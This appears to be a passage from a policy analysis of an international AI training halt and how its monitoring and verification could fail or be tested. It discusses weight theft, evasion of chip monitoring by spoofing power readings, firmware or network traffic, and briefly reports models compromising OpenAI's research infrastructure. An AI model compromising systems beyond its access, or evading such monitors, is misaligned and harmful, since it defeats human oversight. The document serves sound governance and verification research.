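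About 25 similar exercises informed the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China race towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* draws on a few war games, in which teams kept racing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as senior American officials who must respond to an AI emergency. These exercises test how one government handles a crisis, so they do not show whether two governments would keep to a limit.

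These exercises are useful for exposing ways an agreement could fail. A team that signs and then secretly continues its research reveals a gap in the rules, whatever its motives. The exercises are much less useful for measuring how often real agreements would fail, because facilitators' accounts of recurring patterns are not a controlled comparison, and organisers decide how strong each team is, how well it can spy and how dangerous the AI turns out to be. Changing those settings could change the result, just as changing Gan's inputs moves the date on which cooperation ends.

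More games would not solve this. Even if players had kept an agreement in all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the true failure rate could still plausibly have been as high as 7% per game. Players also risk nothing, because they suffer no harm if they race and lose, and give up no industry, army or election if they cooperate. Some may therefore gamble more than they would in office, and others may cooperate more easily. Experienced officials could reduce the difference by playing as they expect their own governments would act, but they would still have to guess what the other government wants.

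## Breakthroughs and commitments that would end the arrangement

An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted could fail later even if every capable state joined and all five conditions held on the first day. Someone might find a way around the limits, or members' other promises might give them reasons to leave.

The table lists the main technical shocks, using the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the earlier assumption that chips run at 40% of their rated speed.

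| Shock | Condition that fails first | Size that breaks the limit | Warning | Could the rules adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden efficiency gain | Substitution | 1.6-fold with 50 hidden H100s, fivefold with 16 | Little | Quickly on paper, slowly in practice |
| Training on gaming cards | Access | About 80 H100-equivalents for a year | Public experiments | Barely, since people already own the cards |
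| Chips from outside the supply chain | Access | About 80 H100-equivalents for a year | Years for a new industry, little for diverted production | Yes, by inspecting older factories |
| Release or theft of weights | Access | One copy | Often none | Only before it happens |
| AI research on permitted chips | Substitution | Progress faster than the limits fall | Gradual but hard to read | Only by checking what the models work on |

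### A sudden gain in efficiency

If someone kept 50 H100s out of the count, the chips could perform about 6×10²³ operations in a year. The owner would have broken the rule on cluster size but couldn't reach the training limit. If researchers then discovered a method ten times as efficient, a year's work on the same chips would equal 6×10²⁴ operations at the old efficiency, six times the limit. Even a 1.6-fold gain would be enough to reach it.

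A larger gain would make legal clusters dangerous too. The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft leaves unmonitored perform 2×10²³ operations a year. Another gain as large as the transformer's, about 7.2-fold, would let them match a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about eight months. A small cluster might benefit less, since some of the biggest past innovations saved more compute in larger runs.

Members might get little warning of such a leap. If the discoverer kept the method secret, other states might learn of it only from the finished model.

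The technical body could lower the limits with a 30-day emergency order. But after a tenfold gain, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to one or two to keep the same margin, and inspectors would have to find every newly covered machine. The draft allows 120 days for the first count, which covers much larger clusters. Unless both governments renewed the order, it would lapse long before inspectors could enforce it.

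A successful alternative to deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that produced today's models, could be worse. Scher and colleagues think such an alternative would probably need far less computing, and they concede that their agreement would not be robust to it. They define AI broadly so that a new method would still be illegal, but inspectors could no longer tell who was using it by counting chips.

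### Chips outside the count

Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. The draft treaty covers them in principle, because it counts any set of chips that work together and total more than 16 H100-equivalents. If each gaming card did a tenth of the useful work of an H100, a thousand volunteers with one card each could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in nine and a half months.

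Slow home connections and the cards' small memories make this difficult today. Hobbyists and start-ups would probably publish early successes, so members might notice the problem early and ban further work on the method, but they could not take back the millions of cards already in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research instead.

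New chip factories are a slower threat. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. As the compute needed for a forbidden model falls, smaller and cruder factories become enough, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these factories to remain easier to find than the clusters they would supply.

Diverting chips from an existing factory might be easier than hiding a new one. If an older plant could make processors a twentieth as fast as an H100, a violator would need about 1,600 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. A standard silicon wafer holds around 60 processors of the largest size, so fewer than 30 wafers could supply them all if no processors were defective. The violator would also need memory, circuit boards and working software, but a regime with a low limit would still have to inspect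 older plants as well as the most advanced ones.

### Release or theft of a model's weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without needing the chips that performed it. Suppose a developer legally trains a model with 9×10²³ FLOP, and a thief steals the weights. The 50 hidden H100s could add the remaining 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 10²⁴, in 58 days, while the whole run would have taken them more than a year and a half. Controls on access would fail first, and detection soon after, because most of the training took place on a legal cluster.

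The rules cannot recover a model's weights once they have been released or stolen, and a theft, unlike a public release, may stay secret. Members could ban the release of any model near the limit and keep its weights inside guarded data centres. However, the draft lets the technical body request copies of models during and after training, which creates another place from which they could be stolen. The body can also authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, and the weights from those runs would be especially valuable.

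Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers of AI able to automate research protect it even against thieves backed by the most capable states. Anthropic does not promise to reach that standard alone, though it plans to fund ambitious security projects. Under the recommendation, actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats. That exception would be risky in a halt between rivals, because a member planning to leave would have the strongest reason to steal a model first.

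AI systems also make it easier to steal model weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A regime that let people keep using existing models would have to protect weights from attackers using such models. Developers must also guard against their own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in the Hugging Face incident, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

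### AI research on permitted chips

A data centre's operator could obey every limit on training while running models to find better training methods. This work would look like ordinary use to an inspector measuring electric current.

If members had planned to lower the compute threshold by a factor of three each year to match algorithmic progress, and that progress then doubled in pace, so that two years' gains came in one, they would have to lower the threshold by a factor of nine each year. After three years on the old schedule, it would be 27 times too high.

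Companies have found it hard to define the point at which automation becomes dangerous. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. That exception may suit a company watching for runaway progress, but it would make the threshold a poor warning sign for a treaty. During a halt, AI could replace the researchers who had left the field, and the unchanged pace would hide how little enforcement now depended on finding people.

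The rules could adapt by letting chips run only approved models, or by using software to check what the models are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists both options, along with measures to keep research-capable models from being built or spreading. But the paper predicts that AI may be doing much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. It would then be too late to prevent such models from being built, and a regime would have to control how people use them from the start.

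### Promises that pull members out

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

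Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. It also promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained that risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, was less specific, and the company's adoption of the measures in it might depend on whether others adopted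 similar ones.

The policies differ most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has dropped theirs. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors takes effect only once it has evidence that they are safe, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A rumour of a breakout would therefore leave OpenAI's commitment in place but could keep Anthropic's from ever taking effect. If inspectors could supply that evidence, Anthropic's promise would support an agreement, because it commits the company to restraint when its competitors show it.

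None of these clauses would excuse a company from obeying a treaty. They matter more if governments rely on voluntary restraint, or if a company outside the treaty crosses the limit and those inside ask to be released. Companies can also do more than their policies require. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing a new version of its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the following month, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such run at the frontier.

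Political pledges and debts give those who would have to order a halt more to lose. A president who has promised to win the race loses face by agreeing to stop, and companies that borrowed against future growth may need a rescue. If these pressures lowered each country's payoff from an official pause by another 0.4 in Gan's main example, even when the country cheated in secret, a mutual pause would be worth 2.1 instead of 2.5, and an undetected breakout 2.8 instead of 3.2. The shortest response window that could support cooperation would then rise from 6.89 months to 12.1. The agreement would never start, because the example begins with a window of only 12 months.

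A fixed restart date creates a different problem, because it rewards members for preparing to restart. Plan A would pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. If compute doubled every six months during the pause, as in Gan's example, members would end it with a thousand times as much compute and 32 times the research capacity. By Gan's equations, progress that would take 18 months at the start of the pause would take about one month at the end. A country that restarted a week early would have a head start of about a quarter of that month, so each country would have reason to fear that another was about to start.

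A fixed restart date would tempt members to stockpile chips, train staff and plan experiments, all of which could be legal. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), written in a personal capacity by an Anthropic employee, calls such built-up potential for sudden progress an "overhang". The draft treaty avoids this problem by making a restart depend on progress in alignment research, but members could disagree about whether there had been enough.

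### Commitments that would hold it together

Members could schedule automatic reductions in the compute threshold. If each reduction stayed in force unless both leading governments voted to reverse it, neither government could block a reduction alone. Members would also have to adjust the schedule to match measured progress. If they assumed that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year and the true rate was tenfold, their threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. They could not schedule for a sudden gain, so they would still need emergency powers.

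A limit on chip stocks would protect both the response window and the restart. If members froze their stocks during a five-year pause and then let them grow, the stretch of progress in the restart example would still take 18 months instead of one. Factories could still replace chips that wore out. But fewer people could use existing AI, which would make the agreement less attractive.

Guaranteed access to permitted AI would strengthen the arrangement by giving members something to lose. Suppose this access were worth an extra 0.4 to each country in Gan's example, and a country lost it once inspectors discovered a breakout. The shortest workable window would fall to about 4.5 months, and cooperation would be possible until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. Members might prefer to build their own supply unless they were protected from losing access for unrelated political reasons.

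Safety research also helps hold an agreement together. In Gan's example, a year of research at the ordinary rate reduces the later risk at each level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But Carlsmith expects rivals would find it difficult to evaluate safety together, and to approve further development, without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Shared algorithms could help the weaker side catch up if the agreement collapsed. Gan's result requires only that the two countries do matching amounts of research and can verify it, so each could work separately and publish the findings that were safe to share.

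### How one failure sets off another

Several small shocks can together push a training run over the limit, even if none would do so alone. The 16 unmonitored chips can perform 2×10²³ operations in one run. Doubling the number of chips, the efficiency of training or the length of the run would raise that total to 4×10²³, still well below the limit. Doubling all three would raise it to 1.6×10²⁴, which is over the limit.

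One shock can also cause another. A thief who stole a model able to do AI research could run it on hidden chips, where it might find a more efficient training method. Those chips could then train a stronger model without the large cluster that inspectors look for. A member that suspected this might demand more intrusive inspections, and its rival might refuse them because they would expose military secrets. The arrangement could then lose members before anyone had proved a violation.

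Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that cancelled would release every other member from its commitments, including those uninvolved in the original violation. Company clauses on matching rivals could then spread the race further.

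Members could make this less likely by agreeing in advance what happens after an alarm. OpenAI has such a rule for its research systems. eWeek reports that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they halt the process that caused it. A treaty could require the operator of a suspect data centre to switch it off until they explained the alarm, while every other limit stayed in force. This would work only at sites inspectors already knew about. For a suspected hidden project, members could promise to keep to the limits for a fixed period while they investigated, but that period would have to be shorter than the response window.

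## How claims about such a regime could be tested

Starting a restriction regime and seeing how long it lasts would be a slow way to test it. A regime with a 26% yearly risk of failing has about a 5% chance of surviving ten years, so ten years without a failure would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 26%, or roughly one failure every four years. Showing that the risk was as low as 0.5%, the level needed in the earlier 20-year example, would take about 600 years without a failure.

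Ten years without an incident would also be only weak evidence about the yearly risk. The chance of such a decade is 95% if the yearly risk is 0.5%, and 60% if it is 5%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end the decade favouring the lower one by only 1.6 to 1.

Breaches might also go undetected. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for the first 14 years of the treaty that banned it. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, ten years without a known breach rule out only yearly failure rates above 52%.

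Testing the five conditions separately is faster because organisers can stage many attempts in a short time. If someone makes a serious attempt to cross the threshold once every five years on average, the regime has to stop 97.5% of attempts to keep the yearly risk at 0.5%. Organisers could support that figure with 119 staged attempts if the regime stopped them all, but they would still be guessing how often real attempts occur.

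| Condition | Observable | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of chips that auditors can find | Trace random serial numbers from factory to data centre | More than 0.4% missing under a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, or 0.0004% under a 10²⁴ cap |
| Substitution | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Give some research teams 16 chips and others thousands | Capped teams cut the compute needed by more than 21% a year |
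| Detection | Share of hidden sites found, and how soon | Search for sites that only the organisers know | Searchers miss several of 20 sites, or find them too late |
| Response | Time from alarm to decision and shutdown | Unannounced drills | The decision takes longer than the response window |
| Participation | What rivals let each other inspect or switch off | Small reciprocal pilots and dated forecasts | A government refuses terms that it demands of its rival |

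### Auditing chips and capping researchers

Auditors could draw serial numbers at random from manufacturers' records and ask to see each chip. If they drew 748 chips and found them all, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of chips were missing, which is roughly what Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. Under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, auditors would have to rule out as few as 79 missing chips, which means drawing about 750,000 and finding every one. Testing access under a low cap therefore requires something closer to a full count than a sample.

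Auditors cannot sample chips that nobody recorded, so they would also have to compare the amount of memory delivered to packaging plants with the number of finished chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sting operations, in which agents posing as a secret project try to recruit researchers or buy chips. The share of people who accept the offer would measure leakage, and the share who report it would show how far a regime could rely on informants.

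A trial of substitution would start several teams from the same public methods and give some of them much less compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a team with a hundredth of the chips would progress a tenth as fast. If speed instead rises with the fourth root, that team would progress almost a third as fast. Limits on chips would then slow research much less than Gan's model implies. The 21% in the table is the yearly fall in training compute that compounds to a hundredfold reduction over 20 years. By then a developer could train today's 10²⁴ FLOP model without reaching the draft treaty's reporting limit.

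Organisers would have to retest the winning methods in larger runs, in case they failed at scale. They should also score the best team rather than the average, since a violator could copy that team's methods, and let some teams use AI agents as researchers. Even so, a one-year trial would probably miss a rare advance like the transformer. It would also produce the kind of methods the regime is meant to suppress, so the organisers might have to keep the best results secret.

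### Searching for sites that someone has hidden

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing inspections for a treaty not yet in force, already runs searches of this kind. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reported in October that inspectors had begun searching about 900 square kilometres of Namibia for planted sites. The six-week exercise involved about 250 experts, including outside evaluators, and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (Xinhua, 2026). Similar exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

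Tests of whether hidden data centres can be found would be cheaper to arrange, because thousands of small data centres already exist. Their owners could volunteer them in confidence, and some could try to disguise them. A good trial would include unlikely places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster under the sea. The trial would also include ordinary buildings, to count false alarms. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of a million commercial buildings, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 of them.

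Finding 20 of 20 hidden sites would support a detection rate of at least 86%, at 95% confidence. Finding 19 would support a rate of at least 78%. The CTBTO aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Supporting that rate would require finding 29 of 29 sites. These figures assume independent trials, so 20 sites in one region, searched by one team, would be weaker evidence than 20 separate searches.

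The same arithmetic shows how little evidence supports the present limit of satellite detection. In the image-recognition test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the program missed all four sites below 10 megawatts (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts). Four misses out of four rule out only detection rates above 53%, so a method like this might still find half of such sites.

Exercises probably overstate how well inspectors would perform in a real inspection. A CTBTO conference poster, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), acknowledges that some artificiality "is inevitable and cannot be avoided", partly because the organisers can choose the location. A trial run by enthusiastic experts could also overstate what a permanent inspectorate would find, because the inspectorate might struggle to recruit people with similar skills. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala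 University, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### A trial that pays people to break the instruments

The start-up Lucid Computing is setting up a trial of monitoring at known sites. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for real work. Lucid's instruments are meant to confirm where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they are running. An independent team at the institute will try to defeat the instruments, for example by faking power readings, replacing the chips' built-in software and hiding data in network traffic.

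Lucid builds and repairs the equipment but does not see the attack plan in advance. Before testing began, Lucid and the institute agreed to publish the results, including failures. Lucid's targets include detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and using their power use to estimate how much computation they do, to within 10%. The project is due to last 18 months and has no results yet.

Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, and a 10% error at that size amounts to less than two chips' work. If the instruments misread every chip in a data centre of 100,000 H100s by 10% in the same direction, the operator could hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three days. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale up and that its equipment cannot check undeclared chips.

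The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that reruns declared work on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. An Amodo review cited by Lucid found that nobody had begun adversarial testing of that method. The field is small. About 40 people attended a Berkeley workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute, and Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says the work is short of staff and money.

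### Timing the response

An evaluator could test how officials respond by sending them a simulated alarm on an unannounced date and timing their decision. Some drills should simulate false alarms, because a government that treated every alarm as a breakout would also be dangerous. Two years into the pause in Gan's main example, a six-month decision would come too late even if inspectors found the breakout on its first day. A large declared data centre could break the draft treaty's limit within hours, so a drill there should end with the operator cutting the power.

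American and Russian specialists rehearsed test-ban inspections together in Snezhinsk, Russia, in October 1998. According to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, they studied how an inspection team would work and looked for treaty provisions that needed clarifying. A rehearsal for AI would have to continue past the inspectors' report to governments' decision about how to respond, since governments failed to stop North Korea's nuclear program after inspectors had done their job.

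Inspection powers are hard to evaluate if nobody uses them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member state, and the host has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member has ever requested one, so nobody knows whether a powerful host would comply. An AI agreement could require a few such inspections every year at sites chosen at random. Requesting an inspection would then not imply an accusation, and any refusal would be evidence about whether hosts comply.

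### Pilots between rivals

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union later resolved a similar dispute by experiment. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but ratification was held up because successive American presidents maintained that remote instruments could not show whether a Soviet test was over the limit (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*). In 1988 each country set off an explosion at its own test site and let the other's scientists measure it there (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies,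 *Joint Verification Experiment*). The explosions also let seismologists compare remote estimates with on-site measurements. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) put the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves. The treaty took effect in 1990.

An AI version could use one small cluster in each country. Each side would bring its own instruments and try to tell permitted work from staged violations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, finds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It also discusses how the two countries could do research that both would trust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) gives another reason to start small, which is that even an incomplete system creates legal powers and precedents that let governments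 close its gaps quickly once they have the will.

Forecasting questions can track participation between pilots if they are worded exactly. After the September 2026 summit, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange on AI was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but forecasters could disagree about whether a conversation between leaders counted. A better question would specify which officials must meet, what they must do, the deadline, and whose account will decide the answer.

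### Would a regime designed in 2020 have held to 2026?

A backtest applies a regime's rules to past events. Suppose that in mid-2020 governments had capped training compute at the level used for GPT-3, about 3×10²³ FLOP, and had scheduled reductions to match algorithmic progress. OpenAI had just estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months. A schedule based on that estimate would have lowered the cap 23-fold by mid-2026. Ho and colleagues later estimated that the halving time for language models was 8.4 months, which implies that the cap should have fallen 380-fold and would have ended up about 17 times too high.

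A rule that exempted small clusters would have failed, because the scattered small clusters that trained Covenant-72B did more computation in total than it took to train GPT-3. A limit written for the large training runs of 2020 would probably have missed the recent gains from post-training and from using more computation when models run. A rule that relied on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips would have done better, since TSMC and ASML still dominate it.

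The regime would probably have needed frequent revision to hold, but this backtest cannot show that it would have failed. A halt would have slowed the research behind most of those savings. The backtest identifies routes that the rules would have left open, but not how many people would have found them. It is even weaker evidence on whether the United States would have stayed in the regime through two changes of president.

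Hindsight is the other weakness, because anyone who designs a "2020" regime now knows what to guard against. One team could write the rules using only documents from before the start date, and another could then apply them to events year by year. Repeating the exercise with start dates of 2012 and 2016 would show whether 2020 was unusual. Researchers could also freeze the texts of existing proposals, whose caps run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and score them every year from now on. AI regimes are harder to test than most. AMC Insights judges that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An 18-month trial could therefore be out of date by the time it ends.

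### Why component results do not multiply

If tests suggested that each of the regime's five conditions had a 90% chance of holding, and the conditions failed independently, the chance that all five would hold would be 59%. That chance would be 90% if the conditions always failed together and 50% if no two ever did. Testing each condition separately cannot show where in that range the regime lies.

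A violator would also choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of attempts by each of four routes and 30% by a fifth. Their average is 78%, but a well-informed violator takes the fifth route and faces only a 30% risk. The tests could reveal which route that is. Publishing every failure, as Lucid plans to do, helps engineers fix the equipment but also helps anyone who wants to defeat it.

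Organisers could reduce both problems by testing the whole chain. An independent team would get a budget, a year and permission to use any route to assemble a hidden cluster for a harmless training run. Auditors, searchers and officials would try to stop it with their ordinary methods. Such trials would be expensive, and a handful could not establish a 97.5% success rate, but they might expose combinations of failures that nobody had thought to test.

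### Registering predictions in advance

People tend to read an ambiguous result as support for what they already believed. On the day of the Soviet explosion in 1988, the American government announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of its preferred method (Reagan Library, 1988). Advocates and sceptics of an AI regime could avoid this by publishing, before each trial, the result they expect and the result that would change their minds.

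Small trials are much better at settling such disagreements than at proving high reliability. Suppose an advocate expects searchers to find 90% of one-megawatt sites, and a sceptic expects 30%. If searchers then find eight of ten, that result is more than 100 times as likely under the advocate's estimate as under the sceptic's. But it shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 49%, which may not be enough to show that the regime is safe.

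Many existing claims are too vague to test. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made "serious efforts", but if they failed, a defender of the claim could always say that the efforts had not been serious enough. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure processor would take two years. Such processors are still at the design stage after that period, but this does not show that the estimate was wrong, because it concerned how long the work would take, not whether anyone would pay for it. A testable claim would include a budget, a starting date and the attacks that the device must survive.

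*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* contains another claim worth registering, a guess that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Researchers could test this after a narrower ban by counting papers, job advertisements and staff, although some of the missing people might be working in secret. Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether working verification would change leaders' minds. Some thought it would, because mistrust is the most common argument for racing. Others thought governments simply preferred to go faster. The second view would be more likely if the instruments passed their trials and neither government asked to use them.

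### Conduct under extreme stakes

A trial cannot offer a government a real chance of decisive power over its rivals, so it cannot show whether the government would refuse that chance. Officials in an exercise know that the alarm is simulated. A state that hosts a pilot risks little, and one that planned to cheat later would have good reason to comply fully until then.

Organisers could test compliance with gradually larger sacrifices. Two governments might each switch off 1% of their AI chips for a month under the other's inspection, then 5% for a year. If compliance weakened as the sacrifice grew, that would be strong evidence that a halt would not last. If compliance held, the evidence would apply only to sacrifices of about that size. A halt could require a government to give up far more while it suspected its rival of cheating.

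Some technical questions cannot be tested for similar reasons. Intelligence agencies will not reveal everything they can detect, and states will not volunteer their best methods of concealment. No one can test today's inspectors against AI systems that do not exist yet, although a regime might have to stop a secret project that used them.
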